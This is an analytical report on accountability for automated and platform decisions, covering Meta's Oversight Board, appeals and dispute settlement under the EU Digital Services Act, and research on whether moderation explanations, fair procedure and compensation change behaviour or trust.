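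Meta's main objection to marking accounts was that this would attract hackers and false reports. That is a good reason not to identify a dissident, but the Board had asked Meta to mark only certain groups, such as state actors, candidates, media organisations and business partners, and to let others choose whether to be marked. The objection is much weaker for heads of government and large advertisers, because they are already well known.

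Some of the acceptances also committed Meta to less than they suggested. Meta recorded as "implementing fully" a recommendation to give outside researchers access to non-public data about cross-check, but it had committed only to evaluating possible ways to do this.

### A forum that Meta created

Meta announced the Board in 2018, during public anger over privacy scandals and hate speech, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Under the Board's charter, Meta picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other founding members with them. A committee of members now proposes new ones, and the trustees who manage the Board's money formally appoint them. The 21 members serve fixed terms, and Meta cannot dismiss them for a ruling it dislikes.

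Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down. The Board's recommendations about rules and systems are advisory, but Meta must reply to them publicly within 60 days. The Board is a forum by Bovens's definition because it can question Meta, judge it and impose a consequence. But its binding rulings usually cover only one post, and Meta took on these obligations voluntarily.

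The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals was also limited to individual cases. Unlike that tribunal, the Board can criticise the whole system and get a public answer.

### More than a million appeals and about 200 decisions

According to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, the Board had published more than 200 decisions and made 317 recommendations by December 2025. It received nearly 1.3 million appeals from users in 2022 alone, according to its annual report for that year. Even if those had been the only appeals it ever received, it would have decided only about one in 6,500. Nearly everyone who appeals to the Board therefore gets no hearing, although users in the European Union have separate legal rights of appeal. The Board can also take most of a year to reach a decision.

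Paolo Carozza, a law professor and a co-chair of the Oversight Board, told Platformer it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts meant much in themselves. He sees them as a way to press Meta on wider problems.

The Board's record looks much better on that measure. The Oversight Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The Board's staff check this and ask Meta for proof, so the figure doesn't rest only on the company's word, but it gives a small wording change the same weight as a new appeals system.

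Some of the changes helped many people. Since 2024, when Meta acts against a post, it has told the user which rule they allegedly broke, which gives them at least a basic reason. It also relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word *shaheed*, roughly "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. Afterwards, the Board's data team found a 19.5% rise in the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views.

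Another of the Board's recommendations led Meta to let users explain the context of a post when they appeal to the company. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals over posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules, and 80% of the people appealing added an explanation. The Board could never hear that many cases, so its main benefit to ordinary users has probably come from improving Meta's internal review.

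Board members Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also argue, in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, that having no independent oversight is worse. They credit Meta with obeying the Board's rulings and opening itself to public scrutiny, and urge other platforms to do the same. None has yet set up a comparable body, though some people have proposed similar boards for AI companies. In Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Louise Turner (2026) calls the Board an "industry-leading model".

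Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, reluctantly gives it a grade of C. She told Platformer that the Board had given governments and campaign groups an open way to raise concerns, where previously they had needed to know someone at Facebook. But she thinks members hold back because they don't want to lose a well-paid position.

### Money and independence

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. Under the trust's terms, the Board keeps this money whatever it decides. According to Reuters, Meta committed in 2024 to at least $30 million a year for three years.

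The trust protects the money the Board already has, but Meta still decides whether to give more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Platformer's sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. On 28 May the Board announced another $13 million to keep it going through 2028. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, welcomed this as a renewed commitment and said that Meta would keep referring difficult cases. The new funding is less than half of what Meta had earlier promised for a single year. The trust may have savings, so this doesn't reveal the Board's annual budget, but Meta could still let the Board run out of money.

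It is harder to tell whether this dependence has softened the Board's judgements. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and allow some speech it had banned as hateful. The Board had no warning, yet its first statement welcomed the new approach to fact-checking. A divided Board later upheld Meta's decisions to leave up two posts about transgender people. Platformer also criticises the Board's silence over later revelations, including that Meta's rules had allowed chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Carozza agreed that the Board had much more room to speak out on general issues.

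Some of the Board's restraint may have other causes. Carozza told Platformer that members had imitated a court too closely by commenting only on matters connected to a case. In April 2025 the Board did criticise Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, without showing that it had studied their effects on human rights.

The Oversight Board has been blunter in 2026, even with its long-term funding in doubt. Under a trial that began this year, it can also review Meta's decisions to disable accounts, which it previously could not do. In June it said that the way Meta bans accounts raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In September it ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin,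 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). These episodes are evidence against the idea that members simply avoid offending Meta, though public criticism does the company little harm if it can decline the advice.

### The "No Kings" account

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Meta removed accounts linked to "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. It also wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

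In a statement on 20 October, the Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the "No Kings" error. The Board could not explain why the movement's accounts were not in cross-check. Its complaint is consistent with its 2022 opinion, which asked Meta to give civic groups priority over business partners, publish clear criteria for the list, and let anyone who met them apply. Meta refused to take applications and kept many of the detailed criteria private, so a protest group had no way to apply for protection before an election and little way of knowing whether it qualified.

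## Appeals against content decisions under the EU Digital Services Act

In the European Union, people whose posts Facebook removes have a legal right to challenge the decision. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to explain each decision against a user's post or account, reconsider it on request, and cooperate with outside bodies that review it. Small companies are exempt from the last two duties. Platforms used to run their internal reviews largely as they chose, and the Act tries to let users see and challenge those reviews.

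### One photograph, four stages

In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a picture in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The case, described in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), illustrates how the Act applies to a removed post.

The first stage is the statement of reasons. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires Meta to give the photographer a "clear and specific" explanation by the time the removal takes effect. Meta must name the rule the picture supposedly broke and the facts it relied on, disclose whether software found the picture or made the decision, and explain how to challenge the result. The same duty applies when a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, which a user might otherwise never discover.

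The photographer then has at least six months to complain to Meta, free of charge. Article 20 requires Meta to reverse the removal if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and to explain its decision either way. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and Meta may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for human review, so Meta might satisfy the wording even if an employee spent only seconds confirming each software recommendation, like the Israeli officer with his 20-second checks.

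Article 21 adds a review outside the company. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine bodies that national regulators have certified. They must be financially independent of platforms and users, and normally have 90 days to decide. The photographer chose Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its reviewers checked the picture against Meta's nudity policy, disagreed with the removal, and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

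Meta could have refused to comply, because these rulings are not binding. The photographer could then have gone to court, which the Act allows at any stage, and a judge could have ordered Meta to act, but few people will sue over one photograph.

The Act also helps people who want a post taken down. Anyone can report illegal content, even without an account, and can challenge the platform's decision to leave it up. A person threatened by a post can use this right only if she knows about the post, and she also has to choose the right body to review the decision. The Appeals Centre checks only whether a platform followed its own rules, not whether a post is illegal, so HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, sent it just two cases during the test it describes in *Rights without reach* (2025).

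### Billions of explanations

Platforms send copies of their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. In early September 2026 it held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had made 43% of the decisions without human involvement.

Most of these statements have little to do with free speech. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a website that repackages the data, attributes much of the volume to a few online marketplaces. Google Shopping alone can remove hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. The 43% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often software alone decides about a political post or a nude photograph.

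The most common reason in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A user who received only those words would learn little beyond the fact that the platform had made a decision. The message sent to the user may have been more specific than the database label, but the number of statements can't show this, because a platform that sends the same paragraph to a million people adds a million statements to the total.

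The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal. The Act requires companies to explain and apply their terms, but mostly lets them choose what those terms are. The photographer could argue that the blurring met Meta's nudity policy, but it would have been much harder to win an argument that the policy was too strict.

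### What a 30% reversal rate means

In the Act's first two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. The Commission presents this as a success for users. The reversal rate does not show how often platforms' decisions are wrong overall, because people who appeal are not a random sample.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them by mistake, so its true error rate is 5%. People who did nothing wrong are more likely to complain, so let 40% of them appeal, against 5% of those whose posts did break the rules:

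500 × 0.4 = 200 appeals against mistakes

9,500 × 0.05 = 475 appeals against correct removals.

If the reviewers get every case right, they reverse 200 of the 675 appealed decisions, or about 30%. The other 300 mistakes stand because nobody appealed them. If appeal rates were different, the same 30% reversal rate could occur with a far higher error rate. The reversal rate also depends on the reviewers, who work for the platform. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were good or that the reviewers upheld whatever they were given.

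The number of appeals is more useful for judging whether people could review every complaint. Users filed 165 million over two years, or about 226,000 a day across all platforms. At one minute each, reviewing them would take roughly 3,770 hours a day, or about 470 people working eight-hour shifts. At five minutes each, it would take about 2,350 people. This volume doesn't make proper human review impossible, though platforms may have good reasons to use software in appeals.

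### Rulings on posts that nobody saw

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and could take about half of them. Users won 9,092 of its 10,285 decisions, or 88%. Most of those wins were defaults. In 7,378 cases, the Centre ruled for the user because the platform had not sent the disputed material within 30 days. Reviewers examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, users won more than three-quarters of the decisions in the Centre's first report, and about two-thirds of those wins were also defaults.

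The share of defaults depends heavily on the kind of dispute. Reviewers can often follow the user's link to a post that is still online, but they need the platform's help if it has removed the post or closed the account.

| Dispute | Decided by default | Decided after review | Platform overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Post removed | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
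| Post left up | about 1,100 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

These figures allow a rough guess at what would have happened if platforms had sent everything. Suppose reviewers had overturned the missing cases at the same rates as the ones they saw:

(5,000 × 0.35) + (1,200 × 0.52) + (1,100 × 0.63) ≈ 3,070.

Adding the 1,714 cases that users won after a review gives about 4,780 wins out of 10,285, or 46% instead of 88%. This estimate depends heavily on the small sample of suspended accounts, and it would be too low if platforms tend to withhold material in their weakest cases. Still, many users who won by default would probably have lost if their cases had been reviewed.

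Platforms give several reasons for not sending material. According to Courthouse News, TikTok often told the Centre that it could not locate posts. In account cases, the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but some platforms send the text of the user's profile instead. YouTube said that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, and pointed to its own appeals system (The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*). The privacy concern was legitimate, since a suspended account can contain other people's messages and pictures. But it could evidently be resolved, because YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and started sending material.

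The claim that posts can't be found is more troubling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, points out that some platforms do struggle to trace their own decisions from start to finish. If a company can't find the post for which it banned someone, its staff may not have seen that post when they reviewed the ban.

The Act also gives platforms little reason to try harder. A platform that sends nothing loses the case and pays the fee, but the ruling isn't binding, so it can leave the account closed. Under Robodebt, Australia's welfare department at least corrected the debt of each person who won.

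### Who obeys the rulings

The best figures on compliance come from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body, and were analysed by Eder and colleagues. Two of the team work at User Rights and the others work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they all have an interest in the system's success, though their findings are not especially favourable to it.

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. Default decisions inflate this figure too. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favor. When it reviewed the legal substance of a case, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time.

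The final status of the content matched User Rights' view in almost 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of cases against Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta. The same law applies to all of them, so the difference must come from the companies or from the kinds of cases users bring against them. Part of it is willingness to settle. One platform conceded when the case opened in more than half of its cases, and another did so in about 2%.

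The Commission's February announcement left out most of this. It said that outside bodies had reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the closed cases, "restoring content and accounts". But a ruling takes effect only when the platform acts on it, and the Appeals Centre still doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms have done so.

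Regulators do have some leverage. The Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and lists carrying out dispute bodies' rulings as one way to do it. Platforms must also publish the share of rulings they carry out. If a company keeps refusing to carry out rulings, the Commission could treat this as a sign that it isn't managing its risks. That would put more pressure on Meta than thousands of separate rulings it can ignore.

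### A text box for complaints

The Commission has so far concentrated on an earlier stage. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) gave its provisional view that Facebook and Instagram users could not effectively challenge moderation decisions because they could not explain why they were appealing or send evidence. The Oversight Board had reported that Meta let users add context to an appeal in 2024, so the Commission may have meant that users could not write in their own words.

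On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to add a text box to its complaint form and let users attach up to three files. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) adds that users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and that Meta will drop prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first. Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and disinformation (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026)).

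The text box is important because someone in the photographer's position could use it to point out the blurring, which a hurried reviewer or an image classifier might miss. But it will have arrived almost three years after proceedings began. The commitments that EUbusiness lists also don't address Meta's failure to send material to outside dispute bodies. The Appeals Centre took on more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts and received the content in fewer than 100. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are discussing common standards for sharing it, but for now most people whom Meta bans can't get an outside review of the ban on its merits.

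### Costs and persistent complainants

Wimmers, in *The Out-of-court dispute settlement mechanism in the Digital Services Act*, called the mechanism "a disservice to its own goals" while the law was still a draft. One obvious worry is that disputes always cost platforms money, even though users can complain almost for free. A platform pays the dispute body's fees if it loses, and even if it wins, it can't recover its costs from the user unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.

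Few people use the outside bodies at present, but that could change. Platforms rejected about 115 million internal appeals in two years. If 1% of those appeals went to an outside body, they would add about 578,000 cases a year, 56 times as many as the Appeals Centre decided. At an assumed fee of €100 per case, platforms would pay €58 million a year in total, plus the staff time to find the material. The biggest companies could easily afford that, but a medium-sized platform with a few determined complainants might have more trouble. The dispute bodies would also need far more reviewers.

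The bodies' funding could also bias them. Users choose the body and platforms pay it, so one with a reputation for siding with users would attract more cases. The Act limits fees to the body's costs and forbids it to link its members' pay to outcomes, which reduces the incentive to favour users but doesn't quite remove it. The Appeals Centre's results are somewhat reassuring, because it sided with the platform in 41% of the cases it reviewed, and in about two-thirds of those over suspended accounts.

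The complaint that the system favours persistent people is harder to dismiss. A user has to know that dispute bodies exist, which the Appeals Centre itself has called Europe's best-kept secret, then fill in a form in one of seven languages and wait 65 days on average. Organisations are better at this than individuals. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases the Centre reviewed, over a third of the total, so its 59% overturn rate partly reflects which posts those groups chose to report.

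But persistent complainants can also help people who would never file a complaint themselves. One of the three groups, the Slovak association digiQ, reported posts attacking Roma, migrants, Muslims and Jews, among others. Most were in Slovak, and the platforms' filters had missed them or the platforms had never assessed them. The Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review. It sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases, but as of its May 2026 report it knew of only a handful that they had carried out.

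## Whether explanation and redress change people's behaviour

Platforms in the European Union send out about 21 million explanations a day, but counting them doesn't show what users do next. Someone who learns why Facebook removed her picture may follow the rules in future, post less, or carry on as before, and her own prediction of which she will do is not a reliable guide. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, reports a survey of 907 users of the discussion site Reddit a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to say they would post again, but researchers have to follow their later posts to find out whether they did and whether they kept to the rules.

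### Reddit users after a removal

Reddit's volunteer moderators often explain in public comments why they removed a post. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, so volunteers with little time may be able to use bots instead.

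The main weakness is that moderators choose whom to explain things to. Take 500 newcomers who made an innocent mistake and 500 spammers, and assume that explanations have no effect at all. 10% of the newcomers and 60% of the spammers will break the rules again. Moderators explain the removal to 400 of the newcomers but only 100 of the spammers. The repeat rates are then

explained: (400 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.6) ÷ 500 = 20%

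not explained: (100 × 0.1 + 400 × 0.6) ÷ 500 = 50%.

The explanations look very effective even though they didn't change users' behaviour. Statistical models that compare users with similar histories can correct for some of this error, but they can't easily account for what a moderator noticed in the post itself.

*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) summarises research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu on about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. Removals were associated with fewer later violations and more upvotes (Reddit's measure of approval), especially when users received an explanation or guidelines. But people tend to lose a post when they are behaving unusually badly, and many would have calmed down anyway, so the removals may not have caused all of the improvement.

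Users may behave better after a moderator deletes their comment simply because they have cooled off. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) separates the effect of deletion from the effect of time, using data from ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Moderators there sometimes take a while to delete a bad comment, and some users keep commenting in the meantime. If users were simply cooling off, the improvement should appear during that gap, before they know about the deletion. Deletion reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but Srinivasan and colleagues found no evidence that it caused other improvements. The method only works for people active enough to comment during the gap, and it tests deletion rather than explanation.

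Randomised experiments deal with both problems, but few of them concern explanations. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials of making offensive content less visible on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Neither had a significant effect on how often people visited, what they read or what they posted, including how much offensive content they wrote. With samples of this size, a large effect would have been hard to miss. The trials suggest that platforms can't expect people to become more polite just because they see less abuse, though they don't show that explanations would have worked better. A useful next trial would give half of the people whose posts are demoted the kind of explanation that European law requires in such cases.

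### Perceived fairness at Twitter and Facebook

Procedural justice theory predicts that people who feel fairly treated will follow rules more willingly. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) tested this in collaboration with Twitter. The researchers surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken one of the platform's rules, and matched their answers with logs of their violations from six months before the survey to 90 days after it. People who felt more fairly treated were less likely to break the rules again, even after the researchers allowed for past violations.

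The effect was small, with a coefficient of −0.05. If this is a standardised figure, as the notation suggests, a user who was one standard deviation above average in perceived fairness was only a twentieth of a standard deviation below average in later violations. On its own, a correlation of that size would account for

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%,

of the variation between users. That might still be worthwhile for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but it would be almost useless for predicting what any one of them will do.

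The survey is more informative about why people break rules. One in ten respondents didn't know that Twitter had rules. Nearly a third thought their tweet was appropriate, 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. Many of these people could plausibly learn something from a clear explanation. But users who are furious with a company may be less likely to fill in its survey, and some of those who wanted to cause harm may not have admitted it.

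An earlier experiment at Facebook, by some of the same researchers, is better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers randomly chose some users whose posts Facebook had removed and sent them a message about its rules and the fairness of its enforcement. Katsaros and colleagues note that these users were less likely to have later posts removed. Because the users were chosen at random, the result can't be due to moderators picking the most promising people.

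It is less clear why the message worked. The comparison group received no message, so a plain reminder of the rules might have worked as well. Katsaros and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nathan Matias, who found that new members of the subreddit r/science complied more when its discussions displayed the rules. Facebook's message also did not change the company's procedure. People responded to being told that the process was fair, which is close to the manipulation MacCoun warned about.

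### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from policing, where critics dispute what it proves. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) revisited their 2017 essay challenging the widely held view that fair treatment by the police makes people more willing to obey the law and so reduces crime. They did not deny that people who report fair treatment also tend to be more law-abiding, but objected that earlier studies had not ruled out causation in the opposite direction.

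The Twitter survey can't easily show whether fair treatment changes behaviour, because users who already accept the platform's rules may both find a removal fair and be less likely to offend again. Past violations are only a rough measure of that attitude. The same difficulty arises with police stops. A driver who respects the police is polite to the officer, gets a polite answer and remembers the stop as fair. She was never likely to break the law, so the officer's manners did not cause her later good behaviour.

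Nagin and Telep reviewed newer research and still found only weak evidence that fair treatment reduces crime. They did find encouraging evidence that training changes police officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves how people see the police.

Procedural-justice researchers have responded by testing the reverse explanation directly. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner et al., 2019) reports a survey that followed people over time and included an experimental vignette, a short description of an invented encounter with the police. Unlike in a real encounter, a participant's own manners can't affect how the invented officer behaves, so researchers can compare how much the officer's conduct and the participant's earlier views each influence the judgement of fairness. However, a vignette can't show whether an officer's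 fairness changes what people do months later.

*Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* reviews a dispute from 1989 to 1991 over whether people's views of the US Supreme Court's procedures affected their compliance with its unpopular rulings. James Gibson had argued that they did not. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that there was an indirect effect, because people who thought the procedures were fair also saw the Court as more legitimate. Gibson questioned whether the belief in fairness caused the belief in legitimacy or the reverse, and neither side had conclusive evidence.

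An experiment in Canberra shows how randomised and correlational evidence can differ. Researchers randomly assigned drink-drivers to an ordinary court or to a restorative conference, a meeting meant to confront offenders with the harm they had done without humiliating them. The assignment had no direct effect on reoffending. But in both groups, people who felt fairly treated supported the law more and reoffended less. Supporters of the theory can say that conferences work only if they feel fair, which may be true. A sceptic can reply that feeling fairly treated was not randomly assigned, so its link with reoffending may have other causes.

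The Facebook experiment is the best answer to the critics because it sent messages at random, so recipients' earlier attitudes can't have determined who got one. It supports the fairly narrow claim that telling people about the rules and how a platform enforces them can reduce later violations. Thacher's *The limits of procedural justice* similarly argues that although decades of research have shown that perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy go together, there is little evidence that deliberate efforts to police more fairly will substantially improve public cooperation. It adds that tactics which do secure compliance still need moral and legal scrutiny.

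*Procedural justice and legal compliance* proposes valuing fair procedure for its own sake and expecting less from it as a means of crime control. Valuing it for its own sake is also a sounder basis for the four tests. The woman whose housing benefit stopped because of somebody else's job should get a hearing even if it has no effect on how well she obeys the law.

### Compliance or silence

Violations can fall because users follow the rules or because they stop posting. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two using 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million Reddit users from 2021 to 2025. They defined self-censorship as an unusually large drop in posting after a removal, resistance as an unusually high rate of further moderation, and compliance as the absence of both.

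They gave each user a probability of self-censorship instead of a yes or no:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))),

where x is the natural logarithm of the number of posts after the removal divided by the number before it, counting the removed post. Someone who goes from 20 posts to 10 has an x of about −0.69, which gives a 16% probability of self-censorship. If moderators never act against her again, her compliance score is about 84%. Someone who keeps posting at the same rate scores about 93%. A user who is frightened into halving her posts therefore still counts mostly as compliant, and the measure picks up only severe withdrawal.

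Explanations from bots had the best results. Users who heard from an account shared by a team of moderators scored 8.5 percentage points higher on self-censorship than users who heard from a bot, and those who heard from an individual moderator scored 7.2 points higher. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally, and that an anonymous team makes an appeal seem impossible.

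The difference between bots and people could also reflect the kinds of violation they handle. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account being too new, against 18% of the messages from team accounts. An account stops being too new with time, even if its owner learns nothing. The difference persisted within each type of violation, but these categories are broad, and human moderators may well deal with the more serious cases in each.

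The study also suggests that explaining more does not always help. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, and the association was almost five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Messages with more logical reasoning were associated with less resistance when the violation concerned formatting. Explanations plausibly help most when they tell people about something they can easily fix. But the link between length and resistance may also arise because moderators write their longest messages to the users who give them the most trouble. Most users in the data were never moderated again, whatever message they received.

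Explanations may encourage other people to take part. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha used 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits to match users who had seen an explanation of why somebody else's post was removed with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one posted more afterwards. Even after matching, they may have been keener to take part from the start, because people who read more threads also see more explanations. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that public explanations mostly discourage people from posting.

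### Compensation in Iraq and Afghanistan

In war, the relevant behaviour is whether civilians help troops or the people attacking them. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, used records of where and when violence occurred in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. When Coalition forces killed civilians, insurgent violence increased in the following period. When insurgents killed civilians, insurgent violence fell, though not in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. One likely reason is that civilians punish whichever side harms them by deciding what to tell the other. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* tested this with records of tips to Coalition forces. Tips became less frequent after those forces killed civilians and more frequent after insurgents did.

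Silverman (2020), in *Too Late to Apologize?*, used data on 4,046 condolence payments from Coalition forces to Iraqi civilians to examine whether compensation can offset this reaction. The payments were associated with less insurgent violence.

Commanders did not hand out money at random, which makes the effect of payments hard to measure. Officers can visit a bereaved family more easily in a quiet district, so payments could appear to calm places that were already calm. The bias could also run the other way, because troops have more families to pay where they kill more civilians, and those are often the most violent areas. Researchers who know the place and date of each payment can compare a district with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as its terrain or religious make-up. They can also allow for how many civilians had been harmed there. But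 if a new commander starts paying families and in the same month tells soldiers to fire less often at checkpoints, researchers using this method can't tell which change mattered.

Blair's *Restitution or Retribution?* studies people whom Coalition forces in Iraq detained, judged innocent and released between 2004 and 2008, some with compensation. Blair used differences in how the money was allocated that plausibly had nothing to do with local violence, and found that more compensation went with fewer attacks. The reduction was greatest for the kinds of attack that civilians are most likely to report, which fits the theory about informing. It was also larger where the military was making other reforms to win over the population, so the effect probably did not come from the money alone.

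Evidence from Afghanistan comes closer to an experiment. In *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars*, Lyall (2019) studied an American-funded programme that investigated 1,061 incidents in which civilians had been harmed. About half of the incidents led to aid, and Lyall argues that the selection was as good as random. Because civilians had been harmed in all of these places, the comparison isolates the effect of aid much better than one between places with and without casualties. Taliban attacks on international forces fell where people had received aid. This result depends on the selection being as good as random. If aid workers could more easily finish their work in areas that the Taliban were already leaving, the decline in attacks there would have happened without the aid.

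All these studies measure attacks in an area, so they can't show that the bereaved families forgave anyone. A family may take the money because it needs to eat, and still tell the soldiers nothing. The studies also don't separate the effect of the money from that of the apology or visit that may come with it.

The research also explains why an army might pay some victims and ignore others. Gilbert, in *The Gift of War*, notes that no legal norms govern compensation for civilians in war, and that militaries have treated payments as a way to win "hearts and minds". Troops who patrol a town every day need its residents' help. Commanders who strike from a distance, as at Minab, need that help much less, so this evidence would give them little reason to compensate the families or rebuild the staff who used to investigate such deaths.

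### Welfare claimants who stay away

There is little evidence from welfare. Figures on how many people later avoided claiming benefits are no better for the Dutch childcare scandal than for Robodebt. Tax offices have tested fairer wording in letters by counting who complied afterwards, but we can learn little from those tests about claimants who receive a demand when they owe nothing.

A better study would be possible in principle. The Dutch tax authority's model selected parents by risk score, so researchers could compare families just above the cut-off with nearly identical families just below it and see which claimed childcare benefit again. But the scores for 2014 are lost, so the data would have a gap for that year, and the unlabelled Robodebt files would make it hard to follow people in Australia.

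Repayment is a poor substitute for this missing evidence. If the student in the Robodebt example pays the A$3,900 she never owed, the department's accounts will record the payment just as if she had been overpaid. The department will also save money if the experience stops her from claiming when she next loses a job.

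## Whether explanations, human review and appeals raise trust

Researchers know more about whether people trust automated decisions than about what people do after receiving one, mainly because trust is easier to measure. They typically describe an invented case to a few hundred volunteers, vary a detail such as the right to appeal, and ask everyone to rate what happened. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, and only 12.4% on survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what participants read. Ordinary surveys can measure distrust of automated decisions, but researchers need experiments to test whether an explanation or an appeal would reduce it.

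### Kim's loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three safeguards in one experiment. They told 267 people about Kim, an invented customer who had applied to a bank for a loan online. Everyone learned which facts the bank had asked for, such as income and credit score, and that an automated process had refused the loan. The researchers randomly varied the rest:

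- About half of the participants also saw how much weight each fact had carried and what would have changed the answer.
- About half read that a bank employee checked the decision if the algorithm's confidence was low. The others read that no person was involved.
- Some read that Kim could not appeal, some that Kim could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, and some that Kim could ask a different person to decide again from the original file.

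Participants then rated the information Kim had received, the procedure and the fairness of the whole process. To measure the size of an effect, the researchers used partial eta squared, which is

variation due to the safeguard ÷ (variation due to the safeguard + unexplained variation).

Explanations had an effect size of 0.22 on ratings of information, and the right to appeal had an effect size of 0.14 on ratings of procedure. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.14 or more large. The effect size for human oversight was less than 0.01, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did. Whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday also made no difference.

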